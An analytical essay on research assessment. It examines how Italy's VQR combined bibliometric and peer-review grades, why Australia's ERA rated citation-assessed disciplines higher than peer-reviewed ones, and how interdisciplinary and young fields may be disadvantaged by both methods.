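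A panel that graded papers without seeing the journals or authors would show how much other panels rely on these cues, but not which grades were better. Huber and colleagues' experiment has the same limit, because nobody knows whether the manuscript deserved the verdict it got under Smith's name or Inoua's. To call a shortcut harmful, we would need a measure of quality that does not depend on the cue. *Merit or networks?* (2026) makes this point about favouritism in publishing, where the usual controls, such as earlier citations and the institution's prestige, already reflect the authors' connections. It proposes a quality signal formed before publication from the text of working papers, without the authors' names.

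To check the quick grades in a national assessment, specialists could spend several hours on each paper in a sample, with author and journal names removed, and look for errors that others can verify. In empirical fields, later replications could provide a further check. If the quick grades matched these results about equally well for famous and unknown authors, and for major and minor journals, the shortcut would simply save time. If equally sound papers from minor journals consistently received lower grades, the shortcut would be harmful even if the average error were small, because the errors would not cancel out for departments that publish in those journals.

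## Italy's attempt to use both methods interchangeably

In two rounds of the VQR, covering research from 2004–2010 and 2011–2014, Italy added up grades from an algorithm and grades from reviewers as if they were interchangeable. University funding depended partly on the totals. According to *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, the share of the government's main university fund tied to assessment results rose from 2.2 per cent in 2009 to 28 per cent in 2019.

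ANVUR, the agency in charge, tested in both rounds whether the two methods agreed well enough to mix, and concluded that they did. The economist Alberto Baccini and the engineer Giuseppe De Nicolao looked at the same figures and concluded the opposite.

### How the algorithm graded an article

In the 2004–2010 round, university researchers each submitted three outputs, and ANVUR placed every output in one of four merit classes. A ministerial decree defined the classes by position on a quality scale supposedly shared by the international scientific community. The top 20 per cent was Excellent (1 point), the next 20 per cent Good (0.8), the next 10 per cent Acceptable (0.5), and the bottom half Limited (0).

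Nobody has written such a scale down, so the science panels approximated it with citations and journal metrics. *Do they agree?* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2016) describes the procedure. An algorithm compared each article's citations with those of all articles worldwide from the same subject category and year, and placed the article in the top 20 per cent, the next 20, the next 10 or the bottom half. It then placed the journal in one of the same four bands by impact factor. A four-by-four grid gave the grade for each combination of bands. An article in the top band for both citations and impact factor was graded Excellent.

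Sometimes the two indicators conflicted, for example when a high-impact journal had published an article that hardly anyone cited. The panel then marked that cell of its grid "IR", for informed review, and two reviewers who could see the article's citation count and the journal's impact factor graded it. Reviewers also graded all books, book chapters and articles in journals that the databases didn't cover. The panels drew up at least 48 different grids, which determined how much citations counted relative to the journal and which conflicts went to reviewers.

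Even the algorithm's own grades were not always comparable between subjects. In subjects where the most cited articles usually appear in the journals with the highest impact factors, more articles reach the top band for both citations and impact factor, so an Excellent is easier to get. ANVUR knew about this problem and published adjusted scores in 2014.

The economics and statistics panel used a simpler method. It sorted journals into the four classes and gave each article its journal's class, so the indicators could not conflict. The 2011–2014 round kept the general design but asked university researchers for two outputs each and used five classes, worth 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 points.

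### How mixing can change a ranking

The system is fair to universities if reviewers and the algorithm would, on average, give the same work the same score. They don't have to match on every article, because random differences largely cancel in a department's total. But if reviewers are consistently stricter, for example if they would score any department 0.15 lower than the algorithm, departments with more work under review lose points.

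| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Average if the algorithm graded everything | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Average if reviewers graded everything | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Share of work that reviewers grade | 10% | 40% |
| Average under the mixed system | 0.585 | 0.56 |

Department B is better than A according to both methods but ranks below it, because the stricter reviewers lower B's score by 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 points and A's by only 0.015.

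Something like this may have happened in Italy. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, point out that reviewers gave lower scores on average. The share of articles with conflicting indicators also varied widely between research areas, from 0.9 to 26.5 per cent in the first round and from 0.1 to 19.2 per cent in the second. Areas with more peer review generally had lower average scores. This could be because reviewers were stricter or because the work they received was weaker, and Baccini and De Nicolao acknowledge that nobody can separate the two explanations.

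The gap was small in economics and statistics. Baccini and De Nicolao give the class totals for the 590 articles from these fields in ANVUR's first experiment, which work out to an average score of 0.56 under the journal ranking and 0.54 under peer review. With a gap of 0.02, department B would have kept its lead.

ANVUR and its critics argued mostly about kappa, which doesn't measure the average difference between the reviewers' grades and the algorithm's. Kappa would be low if reviewers always graded one class lower than the algorithm, and a ranking that mixed the two methods would then be biased. It would also be low if the two differed at random, but those differences would mostly average out in a large department's score. A low kappa is therefore a reason to compare the average grades, but it doesn't by itself prove that the rankings were wrong.

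### The two experiments

For each experiment, ANVUR drew a random sample of about a tenth of the journal articles that universities and research institutes had submitted in the sciences and in economics and statistics (plus psychology in the second experiment). It stratified the sample to represent each research area roughly in proportion. Two reviewers graded each article, and ANVUR compared the resulting peer review grade with the algorithm's.

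It measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. Ordinary kappa counts only exact matches, so a disagreement between Excellent and Good is as bad as one between Excellent and Limited. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted κ = (average credit − credit expected by chance) ÷ (1 − credit expected by chance).

With four classes, the usual linear weights give a credit of 1 for a match, 0.67 for grades one class apart, 0.33 for two classes and 0 for three. ANVUR preferred weights based on its own scores, where the credit is 1 minus the difference in points. Excellent against Acceptable then gets 0.5 and Good against Limited only 0.2, although both pairs are two classes apart. Baccini and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but there is a reasonable case for it because the weights reflect how many points an institution would gain or lose if the other method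 had graded the article.

The economics articles show how much depends on partial credit. The two methods gave the same class to 311 of the 590 articles, or 52.7 per cent, and chance would have produced 24.7 per cent. Unweighted kappa is therefore

(0.527 − 0.247) ÷ (1 − 0.247) = 0.37.

With ANVUR's weights, the credit expected by chance is 0.558. The kappa of 0.54 in the panel's report implies an average credit of about 0.798, since

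(0.798 − 0.558) ÷ (1 − 0.558) = 0.54.

Linear weights also give a kappa of 0.54. The choice of weights matters more in agricultural and veterinary sciences, where kappa is 0.28 under linear weights and 0.34 under ANVUR's.

The table shows the results with ANVUR's weights, as Baccini and colleagues recalculated them from the raw data.

| | 2004–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles submitted | 99,005 | 77,159 |
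| Articles sampled | 9,199 | 7,667 |
| Articles that ANVUR analysed | 7,597 | 6,041 |
| Peer review and algorithm, all areas | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Economics and statistics | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Range across the other areas | 0.17–0.35 | 0.17–0.27 |
| First and second reviewer, same articles | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The lower figures for 2011–2014 don't necessarily mean that agreement got worse, because the second experiment used five classes instead of four, so there were more ways for the two methods' ratings to differ.

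Most of the articles missing from ANVUR's analysis had conflicting indicators. The algorithm gave them no grade, so ANVUR dropped them, and it did not mention this in its reports on the first experiment. These articles were harder to judge. In the first experiment, the two reviewers agreed on them at a kappa of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the rest. The VQR moved these same articles from the algorithm to reviewers, so the experiments could not test whether the switch changed their grades.

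When Baccini and colleagues gave the missing articles no credit, kappa fell to 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. These figures are a reasonable guide to how many articles the algorithm could settle on its own. They are a harsh test of the grades it did produce, because ANVUR had designed the algorithm to pass difficult cases on.

The second experiment also lost data because some reviewers declined to take part. In medicine, 231 of the 1,524 sampled articles (15 per cent) lacked a complete peer review, compared with 1 per cent in physics. Baccini and colleagues show that the differences between areas are not due to chance, and they warn that the missing articles may bias the estimates in unpredictable ways.

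### Did the algorithm beat a second reviewer?

ANVUR claimed that peer review agreed better with the algorithm than the two reviewers did with each other. Ancaiani and colleagues, who published the first experiment's results in a journal in 2015, concluded that combining peer review with bibliometrics might be more reliable than combining two reviewers. The kappas in the table seem to support them, at 0.34 between peer review and the algorithm and 0.28 between the two reviewers.

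However, this comparison favours the algorithm, because its target was the two reviewers' combined grade, while the second reviewer had to match the first alone. If we treat kappa as a correlation, which is only roughly right, we can work out how a third reviewer would have done on the algorithm's easier task. With two reviewers who correlate at r, an equally reliable third one correlates with their average at

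r ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2).

For r = 0.28 this is 0.35, and the algorithm reached 0.34. In the second experiment a third reviewer would have reached about 0.30, and the algorithm reached 0.26. So the algorithm did about as well as a third reviewer, or slightly worse. That is respectable for a method that costs so little, but it doesn't support the claim that a reviewer is better paired with the algorithm than with another reviewer.

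### Is 0.34 good enough?

In its official report on the first experiment, ANVUR called the agreement "more than adequate" and said it fully justified using both methods. Baccini and De Nicolao compared this description with five published scales for interpreting kappa, by Landis and Koch, Altman, Fleiss, Stemler and Tsai, and George and Mallery.

| Scale | Label for 0.34 | Label for 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
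| Landis and Koch | Fair | Moderate |
| Altman | Fair | Moderate |
| Fleiss | Poor | Fair to good |
| Stemler and Tsai | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| George and Mallery | Unacceptable | Poor |

Outside economics and statistics, kappas for research areas and their subfields ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. Baccini and De Nicolao read these as unacceptable, poor or at most fair, and none would rate above adequate on any scale they list. But the scales are conventions, and the same kappa can get different labels on different scales. Baccini and colleagues also note that the scales are meant for unweighted kappa. The partial credit given in weighted kappa raised the values considerably in economics, so a weighted 0.34 probably represents weaker agreement than an unweighted 0.34.

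The labels also don't reflect what the grades are for. ANVUR needed to show how far institutions' scores would have moved, which no scale for kappa can measure.

One of the agency's arguments fails no matter which scale is used to interpret kappa. Ancaiani and colleagues noted that kappa was always statistically different from zero and took this as a sign of "fundamental agreement". But in a sample of several thousand articles, even a very small kappa differs significantly from zero, so the test rules out pure chance without establishing that the agreement is strong enough to be useful.

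### The dispute over economics

Economics and statistics was the only area with a kappa above 0.5. Bertocchi and colleagues, who had served on the area's panel, published the result in *Research Policy* in 2015. They concluded that assessment agencies could use bibliometrics with confidence because peer review would give highly correlated results.

Baccini and De Nicolao found that the area's kappa was too high to fit the pattern of the other nine, and argued that the panel had effectively run a different experiment. Its members had built the journal ranking that replaced the algorithm, and the reviewers received this ranking. Articles in ranked journals normally got their grades automatically, so a reviewer who was sent one could guess that it belonged to the experiment. The panel members who chose the reviewers also knew each article's class in the ranking.

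When two reviewers disagreed, other areas essentially converted the reviewers' average score into a class. In economics, a "consensus group" of two or three panel members could also consider the journal indicators, its own expertise and each reviewer's competence. The reviewers had disagreed on 326 of the 590 articles, so Baccini and De Nicolao argued that the panel itself had decided the grades of more than half the sample.

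Bertocchi and colleagues rejected this in a published comment. They said that the area's evaluation process differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with the experiment, and that the panel itself had graded at most 15 articles. Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Reply to the comment of Bertocchi et al*, responded by quoting ANVUR's reports, including the passage that gives the consensus groups these wider powers. The reports state the rules, but neither side could show how the groups had used these powers without the raw data. Baccini and De Nicolao had asked ANVUR for it in February 2014 and, by their account, never got an answer. A second request in March 2019 succeeded within four weeks.

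*Just an artifact?* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2021) analyses the data in detail and shows that the figure of 15 was too low. In nine cases the consensus groups overturned a grade on which both reviewers had agreed. They gave 23 grades outside the range the reviewers' scores allowed, or 6.9 per cent of their decisions, compared with 0.7 per cent in the other areas. Sixteen of the 23 articles were graded Excellent.

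But the critics' figure was less damning than it looked. The economics groups handled 335 articles, or 57 per cent of the sample, close to the 59 per cent that groups handled in the other areas. The 335 also include articles for which the group merely confirmed the reviewers' average.

The economics groups' grades matched the bibliometric class for 152 of the 335 articles, or 45 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the groups in other areas. Baccini and De Nicolao conclude that the groups boosted the agreement and that the high kappa was an artefact. If the economics groups had matched at the same rate as the others, they would have produced about 79 matches instead of 152. The two methods would then have agreed exactly on 40 per cent of the 590 articles instead of 53 per cent, compared with about 36 per cent in the other areas. The groups' decisions could therefore account for most of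 the difference in agreement between economics and the other areas.

It is less clear that the groups leaned towards the journal ranking. Only 23 of their grades provably broke the rules, so at least 50 of the 73 extra matches came from grades that the reviewers' scores allowed. The reviewers also had the journal ranking, and their averages may already have been close to the journal's class. There is some evidence for this: where both reviewers agreed and the group kept their grade, it matched the bibliometric class for 62 per cent of economics articles and about 53 per cent elsewhere. ANVUR released the reviewers' letter grades but not their numerical scores, so nobody can check how often a group moved away from the average.

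The second experiment is better evidence about the groups, because ANVUR removed their discretion and used a formula to combine the reviewers' scores in every area. Kappa in economics and statistics fell from 0.54 to 0.31, a much larger drop than in the sample as a whole. But the reviewers may also have no longer had the journal ranking, which could explain part of the drop. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo write that ANVUR gave these reviewers no bibliometric indicators, while Baccini and colleagues describe the review as informed.

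Economics still had the highest kappa in the second experiment. HEFCE also found its strongest correlation between REF grades and a journal metric in economics, although Britain did not use consensus groups like Italy's. Economists may agree more than other researchers about which journals are good. The altered protocol probably exaggerated the agreement measured in Italian economics, but it is unlikely to have created all of it.

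ANVUR dropped automatic grading in the 2015–2019 round. Reviewers and panels now assess all outputs, using citation data as an aid in fields where the data are suitable. This removes the most obvious form of the problem, although some fields may still rely on the data more than others.

### The same data by institution

In *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo used the second experiment to compare the two methods for whole institutions. Malgarini and Sarlo work at ANVUR. Each reviewer had scored an article from 1 to 10 on each of originality, rigour and impact, for a total of 3 to 30. The team predicted the second reviewer's total from the first reviewer's, and separately from citations or journal metrics. The target was always a single reviewer's score, so the metrics did not have the advantage they had in ANVUR's own comparison.

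For single articles, the predictions were off by about 4 to 6 points on average, whether from the first reviewer or a metric. For institutions' average scores, both were off by about 3 to 4 points, or 10 to 20 per cent of the score. Citations and journal metrics also did about equally well, which gives some support to an algorithm that combines them. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo conclude that metrics might be an alternative to peer review in some fields of the VQR.

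Their statistical model also gives an estimate of how noisy the reviewers were. On a logarithmic scale, the true values of articles from the same institution have a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5, and a reviewer's errors have one of about 0.6. Using 0.45 for the true values, the reliability of one reviewer is

0.45² ÷ (0.45² + 0.6²) = 0.36.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two reviewers then has a reliability of 0.53. Traag and Waltman assumed 0.5 for the noisier of their two hypothetical REF panels, so their assumption was plausible.

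Most assessments use more than one reviewer, as Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo acknowledge. In their model, a second reviewer reduces the expected error on a typical article from almost 3 points to about 2, but reducing it to 1 point would take six more.

The institutional averages also rest on few articles. About 6,300 articles with citation data were spread over 110 institutions and 11 research areas, so an institution may have had only five or ten articles in a given area. A full assessment has about ten times as many, so random errors would matter less relative to systematic ones. Metrics that match a reviewer in this sample might therefore do worse than reviewers in the real exercise, or better if the reviewers share a bias towards famous institutions.

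### The Italian algorithm on British articles

Checchi and colleagues applied the 2011–2014 algorithm to the articles from REF 2014. Besides the funding comparison, they correlated departments' average grades from the algorithm with those from the panels in each subject. The correlation averaged 0.81 in the 18 subjects where the algorithm could grade at least three-quarters of the outputs, and 0.63 across all subjects. Part of the difference comes from books, which the algorithm can't grade.

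They did not try to adapt the algorithm to British rules, because they would have been tempted to choose whichever changes raised the correlation. This makes the 0.81 more convincing. They also found that large departments did slightly worse under the REF panels than under the algorithm, so in a subject where departments differ greatly in size, switching to the algorithm would move some money towards the large ones.

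The British result supports grading all articles by algorithm more than it supports mixing the two methods. If the algorithm scored every department 0.15 higher than reviewers would, the correlation between the two sets of averages would not change. In the Italian system, where reviewers graded some outputs and the algorithm graded others, the same difference would have favoured departments that published mostly in journals covered by the databases.

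## Australia's choice of method by discipline

ANVUR graded a sample of Italian articles by both peer review and citation metrics, so it and its critics had figures on how well the two methods agreed. Australia's ERA had no such sample. In its four rounds (2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018), the sciences did much better than the humanities. Australian science may be stronger than Australian humanities research, or a high rating may be easier to get from citations than from reviewers.

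### How ERA arrived at a rating

The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds research in every field except medicine, ran the exercise. It sorted research into 22 broad disciplines, such as history and archaeology, and 157 specific ones, such as archaeology. It rated each discipline at each university as a separate unit. The 2018 round covered 42 institutions, 2,603 units and 506,294 outputs, according to the ARC's *State of Australian University Research 2018-19*.

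The ARC consulted the disciplines' representative bodies about which fields suited citation analysis. It used citations where researchers publish mainly in journals and the databases cover enough of those journals, according to its *Consultation Paper* for a later review of ERA. It therefore used citation analysis for most of the sciences, but not for pure mathematics or, from 2012, computing, which it assessed by peer review. It also used peer review for most of the social sciences, with psychology an exception. In the peer review fields, each university selected 30 per cent of its outputs for reviewers to read.

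Committees of researchers then rated each unit from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "world standard" and higher numbers were better. The Australian Research Council allowed only whole numbers and normally expected most of a unit's output to meet the standard for its rating. Other evidence, such as research income, could raise a unit from the top of one rating band to the next but could not lower its rating. The committees therefore had some discretion even in the citation fields.

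The ARC's principles required indicators "capable of identifying comparable levels of research quality across disciplines". But in its 2018 report, the ARC called comparisons between disciplines inappropriate because different indicators applied to each. These positions are hard to reconcile, because readers will compare a 4 in physics with a 4 in history if both mean "above world standard".

The first round also used a ranking of journals, which critics said encouraged universities to game the system. A ranked list is easy to game because researchers know in advance where to publish, and it also causes problems for interdisciplinary work. The Conversation reports that the ARC had dropped the ranking by the 2012 round and had reformed peer review in the humanities.

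### The gap between the methods

Larkins, a former deputy vice-chancellor at the University of Melbourne, counted the broad-discipline units rated above world standard in ERA (*Do Australia's ERA discipline assessments really measure research excellence?*, 2019).

| Subjects | 2012 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Sciences | 126 of 296 (43%) | 259 of 323 (80%) |
| Humanities and social sciences | 94 of 345 (27%) | 124 of 353 (35%) |

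The two rounds covered research from 2005–2010 and 2011–2016, so they had no publications in common. The gap between the two groups grew from about 15 percentage points to 45 in six years.

Larkins grouped units by subject, whereas Possamai and Long, in *Losing faith in the classification and evaluation of research*, grouped 7,117 specific-discipline units from all four rounds by whether their discipline was assessed by citations or peer review. In citation disciplines, 92 per cent of units reached world standard or better, compared with 71 per cent in peer review disciplines. In 2018, citation disciplines made up 58 per cent of those assessed but 85 per cent of the units rated 5, the top rating. If the 58 per cent also refers to units, a unit in a citation discipline was about four times as likely to be rated 5 as one in a peer review discipline.

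Nearly all the disciplines assessed by citations are sciences, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the subject in these figures. Critics point to the exceptions. A reader of Campus Morning Mail, a higher education newsletter, observed that computing was the lowest-rated science and the only broad science field assessed by peer review. Psychology, which was assessed by citations, did well among the social sciences. In both cases the rating seems to follow the method rather than the subject.

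The pattern is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Computing got peer review only from 2012, but a list in Research Career's *Report ranks Australia's research effort* already has it below world standard on average. That list appears to describe the 2010 round. If so, peer review can't have caused the low rating.

Psychology is also less of an exception when measured by the share of units that reached world standard. Possamai and Long found that 71 per cent of psychology units did so over the four rounds, compared with 72 per cent in law and 74 per cent in sociology, which were both assessed by peer review. Psychology may still have earned more of the highest ratings, or pulled ahead by 2018.

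### Competing explanations

Some of the differences between fields are probably real. Only 45 per cent of business and management units reached world standard, and the ARC's chief executive, Aidan Byrne, told The Conversation in 2012 that many people in commerce mainly teach. Ratings also varied widely among fields assessed by the same method. Bloch (2012), in *An uneven playing field*, noted that econometrics and economic theory received higher ratings than applied economics in the first round. Peer reviewers assessed both economic theory and applied economics, yet over the four rounds 76 per cent of theory units reached world standard, compared with 53 per cent of applied units. A general difference between reviewers and citations can't explain that gap, though reviewers in applied economics may have been stricter than those in theory.

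Australian science may also have improved. The Australian Research Council pointed out that the country's relative citation impact and its share of the world's most cited 1 per cent of publications both rose between 2003 and 2016. Neither increase is conclusive, because relative impact also rises if the world average falls, and a country can increase its share of highly cited papers by publishing more papers of the same quality.

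Larkins suspects that a falling world average accounts for part of the apparent improvement. Suppose that the world publishes 100 papers in a field with an average of 10 citations, and that Australian papers average 12. Australia's relative score is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. Now countries with growing research systems add 50 papers that average 4 citations. The world average falls to

(100 × 10 + 50 × 4) ÷ 150 = 8,

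and Australia's score rises to 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, although its papers have not changed. Larkins reports that the average did fall in some disciplines, but the ARC had not published its benchmarks, so he could not calculate how much of the rise this explains.

A score that rises in this way may still be accurate. If "world standard" means the average of everything published, Australian papers are further above it than before. But the score is hard to compare with a rating from reviewers, who probably judge a history book against the good history books they know. Few reviewers would lower their standard because weaker work had appeared elsewhere.

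Several critics think the reviewers were too strict. Anna Sullivan, a professor of education, argues in Campus Morning Mail's *HASS disciplines need numbers they can rely on* that Australian education research does well internationally on citations, while ERA rated it poorly. She blames unclear benchmarks. Sean Brawley of the University of Wollongong adds that committees in fields assessed by citations had common numerical standards, whereas peer review relied on reviewers sharing an idea of quality. Brawley's point explains why reviewers might disagree with one another, but not why they would rate work too low. Sullivan's comparison is better evidence of strictness, although citation databases may cover only the more international part of education research.

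Strict reviewing could explain a constant gap between the methods, but it can't explain why the gap tripled between 2012 and 2018 unless reviewers also became stricter. A falling citation benchmark or a real improvement in science would fit the timing better.

The entry rules may have contributed too. A unit in a citation discipline needed at least 50 articles in indexed journals over six years. In a peer review discipline, each book counted as five outputs towards the threshold, so ten books were enough. The peer review fields may therefore have included more small units, and more weak ones if small units tend to be weaker. The sampling rule should have had the opposite effect, since universities could choose their better work for reviewers, while the citation profiles covered all indexed articles.

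Universities also decided which discipline each output belonged to. In 2012, technology had the lowest score of any field, which Byrne attributed to universities classifying their technology research as engineering. In the next round, according to the ARC's *Research Quality*, technology was among the three fields with the highest shares of units rated 4 or 5. The field is small and the cause of the rise is unclear, but ratings could evidently change a lot for reasons other than a sudden change in research quality.

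### The comparison with the REF

Britain uses peer review in every field, so a similar gap there would suggest that the choice of method did not cause Australia's. In Times Higher Education's *Fresh questions over Australian evaluation of humanities research* (2019), the political scientist Theo Farrell compared the Australian results with REF 2014, where British science subjects averaged 3.07 out of 4 and the humanities and social sciences averaged 2.93. Farrell, who had taken part in both exercises, considered the two research systems very similar. He concluded that the most likely cause of the Australian gap was the use of two methods with no apparent way to calibrate them.

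The comparison makes a large difference in quality less plausible, but British panels may have graded each subject against its own best work. That would produce similar averages even if one subject were much stronger internationally. Farrell's figures are overall averages, which include impact and research environment as well as outputs. The British humanities may also be stronger than the Australian ones.

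The ARC replied that ERA had its own methodology, so direct comparisons with the REF could be misleading. It also said that its committees calibrated ratings across fields by bringing together researchers from different disciplines and deciding each rating by consensus. But each of the eight committees covered a group of related subjects, so physicists and historians sat on different ones. The committee for mathematics and computing did handle both methods, and its members may have tried to apply the same standard under both. They could not have known whether they succeeded, because no unit was rated by both methods.

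### The missing overlap sample

Possamai and Long came closest to comparing peer review and citation ratings of the same work. They took ten universities' journal articles in religious studies, which ERA assessed by peer review, and converted the articles' field-normalised citation scores into ERA-style ratings. The average was 2.5, compared with 2.6 from ERA's peer review. This suggests that reviewers in religious studies were no stricter than a citation-based assessment would have been, but the test is very rough. Possamai and Long set the cut-offs themselves, and the larger of their two databases contained 462 articles, whereas universities had submitted about 1,019 to ERA. The University of Notre Dame Australia would have received a 4 based on six articles in one database and a 1 based on five in the other.

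A proper test would have needed two independent ratings of the same units, in fields where both methods are workable, such as psychology, statistics and economics. One committee would have rated each unit from its citation profile alone, and another only from the reports of reviewers who had read a sample of its outputs without knowing the journal or the citation counts.

Suppose psychology units average 3.9 on citations and sociology units average 3.1 from reviewers. If reviewers gave the same psychology units an average of 3.3, then 0.6 of the 0.8-point gap would come from the method. (The ARC warned against averaging ratings because the steps between them may be unequal, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with the share of units rated 4 or 5.)

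This would have required little reading. If the difference between a unit's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 units would give an estimate of the average difference with a standard error of 0.1. At 20 outputs per unit, reviewers would read 2,000 outputs, or 0.4 per cent of those submitted in 2018. The results from psychology might not apply to history, however, and estimating the difference separately for each field would require more reading.

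The remaining 0.2 points in the example could reflect a difference in quality, or psychologists could be more generous reviewers than sociologists. The organisers could check this by mixing in foreign outputs from the same field and years, without telling reviewers which were which. A strict reviewer would mark down Australian and foreign work alike, so the difference between the two sets of scores would show how Australian research compared with foreign research. "World standard" would then have a measurable meaning under peer review, as it already did under citation analysis.

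### The end of ERA

The ARC had planned to revise the standard. In its *ERA and EI Action Plan*, it promised a new rating scale and information on benchmarking for a 2023 round, a larger pool of reviewers, and powers for committees to exclude wrongly classified work. That round never took place. Campus Morning Mail's *Minister Clare ends era for the Australian Research Council* reported that in August 2022 the education minister, Jason Clare, told the ARC to stop preparing for it because of universities' concerns about workload. He wanted a "modern data driven approach informed by expert review".

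Clare also commissioned a review of the law governing the ARC, led by Margaret Sheil, a former head of the agency. The 2023 review recommended ending ERA, which Research Career's *Clare scraps veto* describes as costly and labour-intensive. On 22 August 2023 the government agreed, at least in principle, to all ten of the review's recommendations, according to the Department of Education's *Review of the Australian Research Council Act 2001*. Clare gave workload as the reason for cancelling the round, so the end of ERA does not show whether its two methods were comparable.

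The planned replacement, the Research Insights Capability, would consist of data dashboards and reports. In its *Consultation Draft* (2025), the Australian Research Council (ARC) undertakes not to "rank, score or rate institutions". Without ratings, the ARC would no longer have to make a rating of 4 mean the same thing in every field. But the ARC's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (August 2026) describes the system as still in development and sets no performance measure for it.

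The dashboards will still need evidence about every discipline. The ARC's *Informing Research Insights Capability* reports that universities and other respondents supported avoiding rankings but strongly opposed judging the humanities and social sciences on numbers alone. If the ARC adds expert review for those fields only, it will again have two kinds of evidence for two groups of disciplines, and it will need a sample of work assessed both ways before anyone can compare them.

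## Interdisciplinary and emerging fields

Australia could have assessed a sample of work both ways to learn whether its reviewers were stricter than its citation benchmarks, but this would not have revealed a bias shared by both methods. Suppose that disciplinary and interdisciplinary papers both deserve an average grade of 3.0, but reviewers and citations both put the interdisciplinary ones at 2.7. The two methods then agree on average for each kind of paper, so comparing them doesn't reveal the bias. If only the reviewers marked the interdisciplinary papers down, the comparison would show a gap of 0.3, which someone might investigate.

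Research from outside a panel's field may be at a disadvantage in both peer judgment and citation metrics, because the specialists who sit on panels also referee for journals and write many of the papers that could cite new work. If they care little for such research, they will tend to grade it lower, keep it out of prominent journals and cite it less.

### What counts as interdisciplinary

Analysts usually measure interdisciplinarity from the fields in which a department publishes or which its papers cite. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, use three attributes. Variety is the number of fields, balance is how evenly the work spreads across them, and disparity is how far apart they are. The Rao–Stirling index combines all three:

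diversity = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of references that go to field i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between fields i and j, from 0 to 1. The sum counts each pair of fields twice, once in each order. Suppose a paper divides its references equally between cell biology and biochemistry, which are 0.2 apart. Its diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An equal split between geology and psychology, at a distance of 0.9, gives 0.45, and if nine-tenths of the references go to geology, the figure drops to 0.16. Many earlier studies ignored distance and so would have treated the two evenly divided papers as equally interdisciplinary.

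Novelty is distinct from interdisciplinarity. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, call a paper novel if it cites a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they also consider how distant the two journals are. Health economics has combined distant fields for decades, so a routine health economics paper is interdisciplinary but not novel.

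A young field, such as AI safety research, has few journals, reviewers and settled standards of its own, but it isn't necessarily interdisciplinary, because its papers may still cite a narrow literature. The studies below measure interdisciplinarity or novelty rather than the age of a field, so they apply to young fields only to the extent that their work is also interdisciplinary or novel.

### A journal ranking and six departments

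British business schools use a journal ranking from the Association of Business Schools in hiring and promotion. It grades journals from 1 to 4, with 4* at the top. Rafols and colleagues found that the higher grades cover a narrower range of fields. The diversity index fell from 0.78 for grade 1 to 0.57 for 4*, which concentrates on management, business and finance. Part of this drop may arise because the 4* category had only 21 journals with usable data.

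They then compared the 2006 to 2010 publications of three business schools with those of three centres for innovation studies, a social science that examines the causes and effects of innovation. In the table, the average journal grade counts 4* as 5. The table also includes citing-side citations, an alternative to field normalisation that the next subsection explains.

| Department | Diversity of publications | Average journal grade | Field-normalised citations | Citing-side citations |
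|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation) | 0.81 | 2.82 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| Sussex (innovation) | 0.78 | 2.65 | 2.79 | 0.12 |
| Manchester (innovation) | 0.73 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| Imperial (business) | 0.72 | 3.36 | 3.34 | 0.13 |
| Warwick (business) | 0.68 | 3.01 | 2.11 | 0.07 |
| London Business School | 0.60 | 3.92 | 3.60 | 0.11 |

All three business schools scored higher than the innovation centres on the journal ranking, but they had no consistent lead on raw citations. Sussex's innovation centre had 5.1 citations per paper, against 5.3 at Imperial and 5.0 at London Business School. The ranking also left out much of the innovation centres' work, covering 43 per cent of Edinburgh's papers compared with 93 per cent of London Business School's.

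This case study is useful but small. Four of the five researchers worked at the Sussex centre, one of the six departments they compared. The researchers call the citation comparison exploratory, and the standard errors of the citation averages are large enough to make ranking the departments doubtful. We also can't rule out that the top management journals publish better work.

The case shows how agreement between peer judgment and metrics can mislead. Rafols and colleagues cite several studies in which journal grades were by far the strongest predictor of departments' results in Britain's 2008 assessment, although the panels did not formally use them. A business panel that favoured the same core management journals as the ranking would agree with it closely, and innovation studies would be marked down by both. The funding formula could then widen the gap. With weights of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for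 successive grades, Rafols and colleagues estimate that London Business School's lead of about 50 per cent over Manchester in journal grades would become a lead of 120 per cent in funding. The estimate is based on journal grades rather than the panel's actual scores.

### Normalising citations without a settled field

Edinburgh ranks last of the six on field-normalised citations and first on citing-side citations. Both indicators are meant to correct for differences in citation habits between fields, but their rankings differ because only field normalisation requires each paper to be assigned to a field.

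Field normalisation usually compares a paper with the average for its journal's category. A science policy paper with 12 citations would score 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 in a medical journal if papers in that category average 20 citations. It would score 12 ÷ 6 = 2 in a social science journal if the category average is 6. For papers in several categories, Thelwall and colleagues divided by the average of the field averages. If the example paper were in both categories, it would score 12 ÷ 13 = 0.92, but the score would still depend on which categories the database lists.

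Rafols and colleagues suspect that innovation studies is at a disadvantage in two ways. Its papers in science journals compete with scientific papers that attract more citations, and in the social sciences it has trouble getting into the most prestigious and most cited journals.

A young field may have no category in the database, which then scatters its papers among neighbouring fields. Creating a category would let analysts compare papers within the field, but their average score worldwide would be 1 by construction, whether the field's work was excellent or poor.

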